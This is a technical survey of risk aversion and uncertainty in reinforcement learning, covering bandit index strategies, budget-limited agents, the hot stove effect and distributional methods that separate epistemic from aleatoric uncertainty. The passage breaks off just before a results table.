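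Scully and Terenin illustrate this with a problem known as Pandora's box. An agent has already found a reward of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The agent keeps only the best reward it finds. If it could open just one box, it should choose the first, for an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the second box has the higher index, 13 against 12, and opening it first is better when the agent can go on to open the other. The agent then ends up with 11.4 on average after fees, compared with 11.3 if it opens the first box first.

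The spread in a box's contents is valuable only because the agent sees the contents before committing. If it had to commit to a box before the contents were decided, the boxes would be worth 6 and 2.6 after the fee, and it should keep the 10.

Always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal if the options are independent, only the chosen option changes, and the agent either discounts future rewards or is certain to finish. It may not be optimal if results for one option carry information about another, or if the number of rounds is fixed. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example with two rounds and two options, in which the agent's belief about the first option's mean is centred on 0 and has twice the variance of its belief about the second's. The second option has the higher index once its expected reward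 exceeds about 0.082, but choosing it first is optimal only above about 0.116. (The coin example avoids this problem because the agent can learn from only one of its options.) In the paper's simulations with two options and short horizons, the index strategy and the exact solution performed almost identically.

### When a loss ends the episode

So far, the agent has lost only the immediate reward when a coin lands tails. Suppose tails also ends the episode. Taking the sure payment twice is still worth 1. Starting with the known coin is now worth only 3/4, because half the time there is no second choice, and starting with the unknown coin is worth 5/6. The agent therefore prefers a sure 1/2 to a fair coin with the same average, although it still maximises expected return.

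Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this effect in general. Their agent starts with a budget, and each reward or loss changes it. If the budget reaches zero, the episode ends and the agent owes nothing further. With a budget of $b$, a reward of $R$ therefore counts as $\max(-b, R)$, and the value of the agent's position is

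$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b, R)\big] + \sum_{b'>0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b')$$

The first term favours gambling because the agent never loses more than it has, while the second favours caution because the agent collects future rewards only if it survives.

In the main example, an AI assistant talks to a user who leaves if their accumulated satisfaction runs out. The table shows the assistant's three possible replies and the value it assigns to each with one round left and a budget of 10.

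| Reply | Possible rewards | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant picks the very detailed answer, because a loss of 100 costs it no more than a loss of 10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour depends on its budget and the time left. If the budget could absorb the largest possible loss in every remaining round, the agent picks the action with the highest true average. With a small budget and a long horizon, it tends to pick the action most likely to keep it going, so the assistant asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly. With a small budget near the end, it ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. The researchers call this last pattern risk-seeking but note that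 it doesn't quite match the usual definition.

The agent in this model knows all the odds, so its uncertainty is entirely irreducible, yet it still has good reason to act on the spread of outcomes. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies an earlier version of the problem in which the agent has to learn the odds as it plays, and trying an unfamiliar option can use up the budget it needs to benefit from what it learns.

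These theorems apply to perfect planners and don't establish what trained networks do. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also ran an informal test on five language models. A player starts with $1 and in each round either takes a sure $1 or flips a coin to win or lose $10. In a three-round game, flipping first gives an expected final budget of $6.875, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. In a ten-round game, taking the dollar first is better. Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the coin in the short game and the dollar in the long one. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, always took the dollar. The reasoning models also took it in the short game when told to answer quickly.

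The researchers do not claim statistical significance, and the prompt's wording allows another explanation. Its rules included that play stops when the money runs out, but not that the player's debt is cancelled. Both models without extended reasoning gave the balance after a loss as −$9, and the sure dollar is the right choice for a player who really owes that money. In the long game, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the correct answer with a calculation that ignored the cap on losses.

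The cap creates a conflict when the person who deployed the agent has to bear the rest of the loss. A larger penalty doesn't help, since the assistant with a budget of 10 treats −100 and −1,000 alike. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safe alternative instead, which is certain to work only if that alternative shares no outcomes with the dangerous action. In the example, the designer would have to add more than 8 to the reward for a neutral reaction to make asking for detail better than the very detailed answer. The assistant would then avoid the disaster, but it would ask for detail when it should answer. Raising the reward for a satisfied user would backfire, because the very detailed answer satisfies users most often. It is simpler to penalise the agent for the whole loss, even after the episode ends, if the designer can. The last-round values then return to 1, 7 and 4.5, and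 the moderate answer is the best choice.

Their other remedy is to have the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by being cut off. The smaller the difference in survival probability between the safe and risky actions, the more extra rounds it must plan for. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer once its horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. At low budgets, though, a long horizon makes the agent so cautious that it gives up much of the reward it could have earned.

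## Risk aversion that learning produces unintended

An agent whose only goal is a high average reward can still end up avoiding noisy options when it chooses options based on past results. After some unlucky results, it stops trying an option and so never collects the data that would show the option was better than it looked.

### The hot stove effect

A learner that underestimates an option stops choosing it, so the estimate stays too low, whereas a learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it, and further results bring the estimate down. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) show that this biases learning against risky options and new ones. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

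Suppose a safe option always pays 0 and a risky one pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. A learner starts with the risky option and switches permanently to the safe one if its running average falls below 0. The probability that it has switched after one try is 1/2, because it may lose that try. After three tries the probability is 5/8, because it may also win once and then lose twice. It is 11/16 after five tries and about 92% after a hundred. The learner's total winnings follow a fair random walk, which is certain to reach −1 eventually, so every such learner eventually drops the risky option.

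A learner's total is exactly −1 when it leaves, so its final estimate of the average is −1 if it left after one try and −1/3 if it left after three. This estimate is always below the true average of 0, and the learner collects no more data that could correct it.

When the two options have equal averages, the learner loses no reward by leaving the risky one. But if the chance of +1 is 0.55, the risky option averages 0.1 per try, and the learner still abandons it with probability 0.45/0.55 = 9/11. It then loses an average of 0.1 per round forever. The learner is more likely to keep the option than to drop it only if the chance of +1 exceeds 2/3.

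A more patient learner makes this mistake less often. If it leaves only when its total falls to −5, it abandons the better option with probability (9/11)⁵, or about 37%. But Denrell and March point out that the slow or imprecise learning that protects against this mistake also makes a learner persist with bad options. If the chance of +1 is 0.45, the patient learner takes 50 tries on average to leave, compared with 10 for the impatient one.

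Greedy learners, which always choose the option with the best record, can also get stuck on a worse option when no option is safer than another. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) analyses a learner that tries each option once, for rewards of 0 or 1, and is greedy from then on. If one option succeeds and another fails, the learner never tries the failed option again, because the successful one's average can't fall back to 0. With success rates of 90% and 60%, this leaves it stuck on the worse option 6% of the time. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even if the learner starts with many samples of each option. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) extends the analysis to problems where the learner knows how the options' rewards are related, and proves that in some of them the probability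 of getting stuck on a worse option doesn't shrink over time. These results concern getting stuck in general, while the bias against risk arises because an option with a fixed reward can never have an unlucky start.

### When the learner keeps exploring

Most reinforcement-learning agents never rule an option out completely. Epsilon-greedy learners, for example, make a random choice with a small probability ε and otherwise go by the averages so far. One might expect the random tries to correct any unlucky start, and they do if one option is strictly better and the learner has long enough. But Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that among equally good options the bias can become total. They call a learner risk-neutral if, in the long run, it chooses equally often among options with the same average. Epsilon-greedy chooses the safe option with a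 probability that approaches 1, provided that

- ε falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite;
- one option pays a fixed reward, and no other option has a higher average;
- the rewards of every other option have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its average.

The result also holds for rewards of ±1, so it covers the random-walk example.

A rough calculation with ε fixed at 0.1 and two options shows where the bias comes from. The learner chooses the risky option in 95% of rounds while its total is above zero and in 5% while it is below, so the total changes at 19 times the rate when it is above zero. The distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the total gets about √19 ≈ 4.4 times as far from zero on the upper side. Every step is fair, so the expected total stays at zero, which requires the total to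 be below zero about 4.4 times as often as above. In the long run the risky option therefore looks better only about 19% of the time, and this share shrinks towards zero if ε does.

Haupt and Narayanan's simulations suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. The learner still settled on the safe option when the risky rewards were asymmetric. When no option had a fixed reward, it favoured the least variable one, but not exclusively.

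The bias can also persist for a long time when the risky option is better. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, report a simulation in which the safe option gave a reward of 0, the risky one gave a reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.2, averaging 0.1, and a third gave −1. The learner still chose the safe option more than half the time after 1,000 rounds. It explored at a rate of 1/t in round t, which amounts to about 7.5 random choices in 1,000 rounds, only a third of them for the risky option. After a million rounds, the expected number of random choices is still only about 14.

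Their later paper applies the result to online recommendations, where the noise may come from measurement. If a platform can measure more accurately how well its own products suit its customers, an epsilon-greedy recommender will favour those products over equally good ones from other sellers. A robot penalised for variable rewards has the same problem when it learns to avoid whatever its sensors measure badly, but the recommender develops its bias without any such penalty.

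### Two ways to restore neutrality

Haupt and Narayanan's first correction divides each reward by $\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the probability with which the learner chose that option at the time. With ε = 0.1, this multiplies a reward from a rare exploratory try by about 4.5 and a reward from a round in which the option was the favourite by about 1.03. The total now moves in rare, large steps when it is below zero and in frequent, small steps when it is above zero. The variance per round is the same on both sides, so the total doesn't get stuck on either one.

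The proof covers two options that each have an average reward of zero, one of them with a fixed reward, and it requires ε to fall more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. In simulations, the correction failed when ε fell as 1/t, and also when the researchers added a third, worse option. Dividing by $\pi$ itself, the standard way to remove the bias from estimates like these, made the learner risk-seeking. By the same rough calculation, the risky option would then look better about 81% of the time.

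The second correction adds a bonus for options the learner has rarely tried:

$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

$t$ is the number of rounds so far, $N$ is the number of times the learner has chosen the option, and $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\rho$ is large enough, the learner is risk-neutral among any number of equally good options. Suppose it tries the safe and the risky option once each, and the risky one gives a reward of −1. With $\rho = 2$, the bonus makes it try the risky option again in round 6. With $\rho = 0.02$, a value at which the simulated learner stayed risk-averse, the bonus alone would not make it try again until about round $e^{2500}$.

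Plain epsilon-greedy treats an average of −1 from one try the same as an average of −1 from a thousand. The exploration bonus shrinks as the number of tries $N$ grows, so it acts as a crude measure of reducible uncertainty and leads the learner to check whether a bad result was just bad luck. Reweighting removes the bias without measuring reducible uncertainty. An agent that doesn't show this risk aversion therefore does not necessarily represent reducible and irreducible uncertainty separately.

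### Smaller samples instead of none

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner's estimate of an option can become biased if the learner samples the option less after bad results, even without abandoning it. In the main example, a learner draws two rewards from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise. Its estimate is the average of all the rewards it has drawn. The mean estimate across learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners have a negative estimate. If the standard deviation is 5, the mean estimate is −0.705.

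The bias arises because the second sample dilutes a lucky start more than an unlucky one. If the first two rewards average 1, ten more draws lower the expected overall average to 1/6. If they average −1, one more draw raises it only to −2/3.

Denrell proves that the average is too low for any distribution of rewards if the learner draws more samples when its first results are better. This also holds if the learner gives recent rewards more weight, as value estimates with a fixed learning rate do. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, but it can be large when there are few.

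A Bayesian learner takes the size of its sample into account, which removes the bias on average. Across all the options it might face, its average belief equals the mean it started with. But if rewards and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most such learners still end up below that mean. Denrell simulated options whose true averages had mean 0 and variance 1, with noise of variance 5 in the rewards and the same sampling rule as before. After sampling, 57.7% of the learners believed that their option was worth less than 0, although only half the options were. The average belief still balanced because the optimistic learners had seen twelve rewards and held more extreme beliefs than the pessimistic ones, who had seen just three and stayed close to 0.

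Stopping early can still be the right decision. When the Bayes-optimal agent with two choices gives up on the unknown coin after one tails, the coin was the better option in a quarter of cases, but with only one choice left, finding out isn't worthwhile.

### Bad samples or a dislike of spread

Zero-mean noise leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged for a given policy. The hot stove effect is consistent with this result because the noise also changes the policy that collects the next data. After three rounds of the random-walk example, the learners' total rewards average 0 because the game is fair. Their estimates of the risky option average −1/3 because learners that are losing divide their losses by fewer tries.

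So a learner can be risk-neutral in its objective and risk-averse by Haupt and Narayanan's definition, which looks only at choices. It would take the risky option if it had an accurate estimate and the option were better. An agent that dislikes spread, perhaps because its developers trained it to, might refuse even then. An experimenter who can control what the agent samples during learning can tell these two explanations apart:

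| Test | If sampling causes the avoidance | If the agent dislikes spread |
|---|---|---|
| Give every option the same number of tries, whatever the results | Avoidance disappears | Avoidance remains |
| Give an option more tries after bad results | Most learners come to prefer the noisy option | Avoidance remains |
| Repeat the training many times | Avoidance follows early bad luck | Avoidance appears in nearly every run |

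The first two tests follow from Denrell's theorems, which show that fixing the sample size removes the bias and reversing the sampling rule reverses its sign. Reversed sampling is the more convincing test because a dislike of variable payoffs could hardly produce a preference for the noisy option. Another way to equalise the samples is to show the learner what the rejected option would have paid, as Pulcu and Browning did with their participants.

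An agent's choices are weaker evidence when its samples aren't controlled. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of the research on people, cites a finding by Dittmar and Duchin that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt later borrowed and invested less. These managers may have stopped sampling risky strategies, but the experience may also have changed how much they disliked risk. The summary reports that people take fewer risks as they gain experience. That finding fits the random walk better, because the chance of having had a bad enough run grows with every try.

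### Trading programs and deep networks

The clearest example in a larger system is a market that Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Several programs were given an asset's true value and learned how heavily to trade on it using Q-learning, a method that keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation. Other traders placed random orders, which made the profits from aggressive strategies more volatile. A program often dropped a strategy after these orders happened to cause large losses, but after lucky profits it kept using the strategy long enough for the luck to average out. The programs therefore ended up trading cautiously, which reduced competition among them and raised their profits above the level of a competitive market.

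Dou and colleagues describe this as "some sort of 'risk aversion'" produced by the learning method. Two further results support their explanation. The extra profits fell with less noise and rose when the programs gave old results less weight, which fits Denrell and March's point that slower learning weakens the effect. But the programs were simple, used identical settings and affected one another's profits, so the results may not apply to a single agent with a large network.

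No one seems to have tested the hot stove effect directly in deep networks, even in 2025 and 2026. The nearest experiment, in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, produced risk aversion through a different mechanism. To counter value networks' tendency to overestimate, its method lowers value estimates in proportion to the estimated randomness of the return. The researchers trained agents to reach a target when the straight route, which was best on average, crossed a danger zone. Agents with a larger penalty were more likely to go around it. The experiment used only one training run per setting and was offered as an illustration. Equal sampling should not remove this kind of avoidance, since the penalty applies however much data the agent has. An underestimate alone is therefore not evidence enough of the hot stove effect.

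The theorem for epsilon-greedy also doesn't automatically apply to policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train many deep networks, including language models. Bad luck still makes an action less probable, so the agent tries it less. But the updates also become very small once the policy chooses an action almost every time, even if that action is the noisy one. Early luck can therefore leave the agent choosing the risky option almost every time or almost never. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to train many copies of a network on options with equal average rewards and compare each copy's early luck with its final choice.

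## Learned return distributions and what their spread contains

An agent that stores only an average for each option can't distinguish a steady reward from a noisy one with the same mean. In distributional reinforcement learning, the network instead predicts the whole return distribution. These agents represent spread, but the standard ones ignore it when choosing an action. The learned spread reflects chance in the environment, but in unfamiliar states it also reflects the network's lack of data, and some of it can be an artefact of training.

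### The Bellman equation for distributions

Most value learning relies on the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action equals its average reward plus the discounted average value of what follows. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argued for learning the same relation between whole distributions:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

$Z(s,a)$ is the random return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, which may also be random. The $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. Averaging each side gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

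Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state from which the return is 0 or 2 with equal chance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the action is 1 or 2.8 with equal chance. If several next states are possible, the agent computes a return distribution for each and mixes them, weighting each by the probability of reaching that state.

For a fixed policy, repeating this calculation brings any initial guess closer to the true return distribution. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this is no longer guaranteed when the agent is also improving its policy. If two actions have nearly the same average return but different spreads, a tiny change in the estimates can switch which one the agent would choose next, which changes the predicted distribution sharply but barely changes its mean.

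### Learning quantiles from single rewards

A network needs a finite way to describe a distribution. The 2017 paper's algorithm, C51, fixes a set of possible returns and learns the probability of each. In QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), the network instead outputs $N$ returns for each action, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, each with a fixed probability of $1/N$. Each $\theta_i$ estimates the return that a fraction $\tau_i = (2i-1)/2N$ of all returns fall below. With $N = 2$, the two values estimate the 25th and 75th percentiles.

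The network learns them by minimising the quantile regression loss. For a sampled return $z$,

$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta) = (z-\theta)\,(\tau - \mathbb{1}_{z<\theta})$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{z<\theta}$ is 1 if $z$ is below $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. With learning rate $\alpha$, each return above $\theta$ raises it by $\alpha\tau$, and each return below lowers it by $\alpha(1-\tau)$. These movements cancel on average when a fraction $\tau$ of returns falls below $\theta$, which is the definition of the quantile.

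The robot's shortcut, which earns 0 or 2.2 with equal probability, illustrates the update. Both estimates start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After a reward of 2.2 | 1.025 | 1.075 |
| After a reward of 0 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Each such pair of trips lowers one estimate by 0.05 and raises the other by the same amount. If good and bad trips alternate, the lower estimate reaches 0 after about 20 pairs and the upper one reaches 2.2 after 24. For the safe route, which always earns 1, both estimates stay at 1.

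The quantile loss is used instead of the more obvious Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the two have the same minimum, but sampled gradients of the Wasserstein distance are biased and those of the quantile loss are not. In practice, developers also smooth the quantile loss near zero. With that change, QR-DQN's median score on a suite of Atari games was 33% above C51's.

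In longer episodes, the agent learns before it has seen the full return. After observing a reward $r$ and the next state, it picks the action in that state with the highest average quantile value. It then uses each of that action's quantile values $\theta_j$ to compute a target, $r + \gamma\theta_j$.

QR-DQN then chooses actions in the same way, by averaging the quantile values. The average is 1.1 for the shortcut and 1 for the safe route, so it takes the shortcut. The network has learned that half of the shortcut trips earn nothing, but the choice depends only on the average unless a developer replaces it with a risk measure. Distributional training still often improves scores, and the 2017 paper suggests this is because it makes learning more stable.

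### What goes into the spread

The learned distribution reflects randomness in the rewards and in the transitions between states. Whether it also reflects the policy's own randomness depends on the method. The targets in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) use a next action drawn from the policy, so the policy's randomness widens the learned spread. QR-DQN's targets always use the action with the highest estimated value, so they exclude noise from random exploration.

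The learned spread also reflects the agent's limited data. *ADDQ* (2025), which uses learned spreads to correct overestimated values, analyses a simple case in which the agent has tried an option $N$ times and the rewards have normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The variance the agent learns is right on average, but its typical error is $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/N}$, which is as large as the true variance after two tries and a fifth of it after fifty. A network also outputs quantiles for states unlike any in its training data, where it has no relevant samples.

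Learning a distribution doesn't separate the known coin from the unknown one either. A network trained on single tosses of many unknown coins would learn equal weights for 0 and 1, as it would for a fair coin. To separate them, the agent needs a record of how sure it is about the distribution.

### Two variances from two networks

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues tried to supply this in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they released in 2019 and revised in 2020. They treat the network's weights $\theta$ as uncertain. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and each gives its own value $y_i(\theta)$ for quantile $i$. Their two formulas are

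$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big)$$

The epistemic part measures how much the estimate of each quantile varies across plausible networks, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the spread among the quantiles after each one is averaged over the networks.

The proof that these add up to the total variance is short. Let $m$ be the average over all quantiles and networks. For any one quantile,

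$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(y_i - m)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i) + \big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i] - m\big)^2$$

because the cross term averages to zero. Averaging over the quantiles turns the left side into the total variance and the right side into the two parts.

Sampling many networks is expensive, so Clements and colleagues estimate both parts from just two, $A$ and $B$:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i(A) - y_i(B))^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i(A), y_i(B)\big)$$

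On average, the covariance reflects only the variation the two outputs share, as in the earlier example of two sensors on one robot. For example, if $A$ outputs the quantile values 2, 4 and 6 and $B$ outputs 3, 4 and 5, the epistemic estimate is 1/3 and the aleatoric estimate is 4/3. The variances of the two outputs are 8/3 and 2/3, which average to 5/3. This is more than the aleatoric estimate, so a single network's spread overstates the aleatoric part on average.

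But the overstatement exists only under this definition, which differs from the law of total variance. In the unknown coin example, suppose the plausible networks correspond to all the coins it could be. For a coin with heads probability $p$, the quantile at level $\tau$ is 1 if $\tau > 1-p$ and 0 otherwise, and its average over all the coins is $\tau$. The averaged quantiles are therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a variance of 1/12. So under these formulas, 1/12 of the variance is aleatoric and 1/6 is epistemic, while the law of total variance gives the reverse.

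After unlimited tosses, the remaining variance would average 1/6 over the possible coins, so the law of total variance gives the better forecast of it. The average spread of single networks, which Clements and colleagues call a biased estimate, is also 1/6 here. Their definition has a practical advantage in unfamiliar states, though, where one network's spread may reflect little more than its random starting weights. The two splits agree once there is enough data to determine the distribution.

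### The cliff and the small games

The UA-DQN agent uses its estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for different purposes. For each action, it subtracts a noise penalty, $\lambda\tilde\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}$, from the average return. It then draws a random value around the result, with a variance proportional to the epistemic estimate, and picks the action with the highest draw. This way of exploring, known as Thompson sampling, leads the agent to try an action more often when it is unsure of the action's value.

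Clements and colleagues tested it on a grid of ten squares with a cliff. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 10 for reaching the goal. On the ledge, wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off the cliff. The ledge route was worth 4.8 on average, and the safe route was always worth 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an agent with accurate averages should take the safe route once its estimate of the ledge route's standard deviation exceeds 1.6.

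Over 30 training runs per method, QR-DQN fell most often, because it took the ledge and also made random moves. UA-DQN without the penalty also took the ledge but fell less. Both versions with the penalty learned the safe route, so the agent's caution came from the penalty the researchers had built in. The version that measured noise by a single network's spread took longer to find the safe route than the version that used the covariance, and it fell more often along the way. Confusing ignorance with noise therefore led to more falls during training but didn't change the route the agent ended up with.

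They also ran UA-DQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, for 5 million steps with ten training runs per game. UA-DQN beat QR-DQN and two other standard methods. They had switched off the noise penalty, so this result supports only the epistemic half of the method. At the end of training, 10–20% of its actions were still exploratory, which they took as evidence that it explored at the right moments. It could also mean that the epistemic uncertainty estimate had not shrunk as it should have.

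The method can miss errors that its two auxiliary networks share. Both learn from the same targets, so if the target for a state is wrong, both can learn the same error and give matching outputs. Clements and colleagues point out that, similarly, a single network's quantile outputs may all be too high. In a small regression test, networks with 10 neurons per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor uncertainty estimates. With 100 neurons per layer, the estimates came close to those of a 20-network ensemble.

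### Four requirements for an uncertainty estimate

What should a good pair of estimates do? Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed four requirements and compared four kinds of estimator:

- Dropout switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its output varies.
- An ensemble measures disagreement among separately trained networks.
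- Deep kernel learning adds a statistical model to the network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.
- An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible reward distributions. The version tested here, PostNet, bases its confidence on how many similar states were in the training data.

The table gives their overall verdicts, which draw on theory as well as experiments.

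| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls with training in the same environment | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exploring by epistemic uncertainty learns faster than exploring by aleatoric | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on epistemic samples generalises better than acting on aleatoric ones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

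Deep kernel learning fails the two comparisons because it produces a single uncertainty estimate that doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Dropout and ensembles pass both comparisons, which test the agent's behaviour, but fail the requirements on the estimate itself. In the experiments, their epistemic uncertainty rose during training or did not settle, and it flagged inputs of pure random noise poorly. An agent can therefore explore well even when its uncertainty estimate doesn't track what it has learned.

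The experiments used three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. None of the four requirements tests whether the aleatoric estimate matches the real amount of noise, and the pole task would be a poor place to check because its physics is deterministic. The evidential network's success in meeting all four requirements is therefore mainly evidence about its epistemic estimate.

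### Evidence that the data cannot divide

Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, used a different evidential method for an agent called CEQR-DQN. The basic version of their evidential model outputs a prediction and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which it calculates

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

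The number $\nu$ acts as a count of imaginary observations, so dividing the noise variance by it gives the uncertainty of the mean, as it would for an average of $\nu$ samples. But the network has to learn $\nu$, and the data don't determine it. The main loss measures how well a heavy-tailed bell curve fits the targets, and that curve depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $c = \beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha = 2$, the settings $\nu = 1, \beta = 1$ and $\nu = 9, \beta = 1.8$ give the same curve, so they fit any data equally well. The total variance is 2 in both cases, but the aleatoric and epistemic parts are equal under the first setting, while 1.8 is aleatoric under the second.

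A penalty term in the loss has to break the tie. It multiplies the prediction error by $2\nu + \alpha + 1/\beta$, which is meant to lower the network's confidence when it predicts badly. For a given curve, this term is smallest at $\nu = 1/\sqrt{2c}$, regardless of the number of observations. In the example, $c = 2$, so $\nu = 1/2$, and two thirds of the variance would count as epistemic even after unlimited data. PostNet avoids this particular problem because it bases its evidence count on the density of similar training states.

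CEQR-DQN also calibrates its quantiles, aiming for 90% of targets to fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles. When choosing actions, it measures aleatoric uncertainty by the width of such an interval instead of using the formula above. Stutts and colleagues compared it with UA-DQN on MinAtar over 25 training runs. CEQR-DQN learned faster, and its best single-episode score was about 1.7 to 2.1 times as high in four of the five games. However, they turned off "sticky actions", a setting that randomly repeats the agent's previous action, because it interfered with calibration. This removed one source of irreducible noise. Higher scores also don't show that an agent has separated the two uncertainties correctly.

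### Newer ways to keep noise and ignorance apart

To catch mistakes that all the members of an ensemble share, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, add the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the observed target. They use the result to decide which stored experiences an agent should learn from again. The standard method replays those with the largest prediction errors, and so keeps returning to noisy ones. Theirs gives each experience the priority

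$$\frac12\log\left(1 + \frac{\text{epistemic}}{\text{aleatoric}}\right)$$

which is the information gained from one more observation when beliefs and noise are both normally distributed. A sample from a quiet option teaches the agent more than one from a noisy option about which it is equally unsure.

In a test with five options that had the same average reward but increasing noise, the standard method replayed the noisiest option too often. The new priority produced more accurate estimates, almost as good as those from using the true distance from each option's mean. On 57 Atari games, with three training runs each, it also achieved a higher median score than the standard method, even when the standard method used the same kind of ensemble.

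However, the added term brings back some noise. A single observed target differs from its mean by chance, so even for a fully learned option with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the squared distance averages $\sigma^2$. The quantity that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues call epistemic therefore doesn't vanish with unlimited data. Dividing it by the aleatoric estimate corrects the ranking, because the ratio averages about 1 for every well-learned option, however noisy.

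Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, take reward noise out of the estimate altogether. A common way to keep ensemble members diverse is to add a different fixed random function $g$ to each and let training cancel it where there is data. In ordinary value learning this backfires, since the trainable part of the network effectively learns from the reward

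$$\tilde r = r + \gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

so the random functions act as extra noise. Diaz-Bone and colleagues use one network to learn the average value from real rewards and another to cancel $g$ on the states and actions the agent has tried. A third passes the remaining uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. In a test on swinging up a pole with a fixed policy, the uncertainty was better at identifying rarely visited states and tracked the errors in the value estimates more closely than with ordinary training.

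The network that cancels $g$ receives no rewards, so noisy rewards can't make a familiar action look unfamiliar. But the estimate also can't reflect that noisier rewards need more samples for an accurate average. After 100 tries each, an option whose rewards have a standard deviation of 10 could look as familiar as one with a standard deviation of 0.1, although the error in its average reward is typically a hundred times larger. Diaz-Bone and colleagues use the estimate to guide exploration, where this matters less than for judging how reliable a value is.

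### Checking the spread against the environment

None of these experiments compares the learned spread of returns with the actual spread in each state. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, made this comparison for QR-DQN, C51 and the variant without fixed quantile levels from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). He saved the state of a game, restarted it 2,000 times for each of the two actions with the highest predicted average returns, and recorded the returns.

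His measure is the average gap between the two actions' matching quantiles, minus the difference between their means. It is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. For the robot's two routes, with quantile values of 1 and 1 against 0 and 2.2, the measure is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. A large value means the network predicts a trade-off between risk and reward.

In an early version of the audit, copying a game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future and all the predicted risk looked false. Prasad fixed this by giving each copy a new seed. The table shows his results for QR-DQN on three MinAtar games, with five training runs each. He judged which action was safer by comparing the average of each action's worst 10% of returns, in states where the restarts showed a clear difference.

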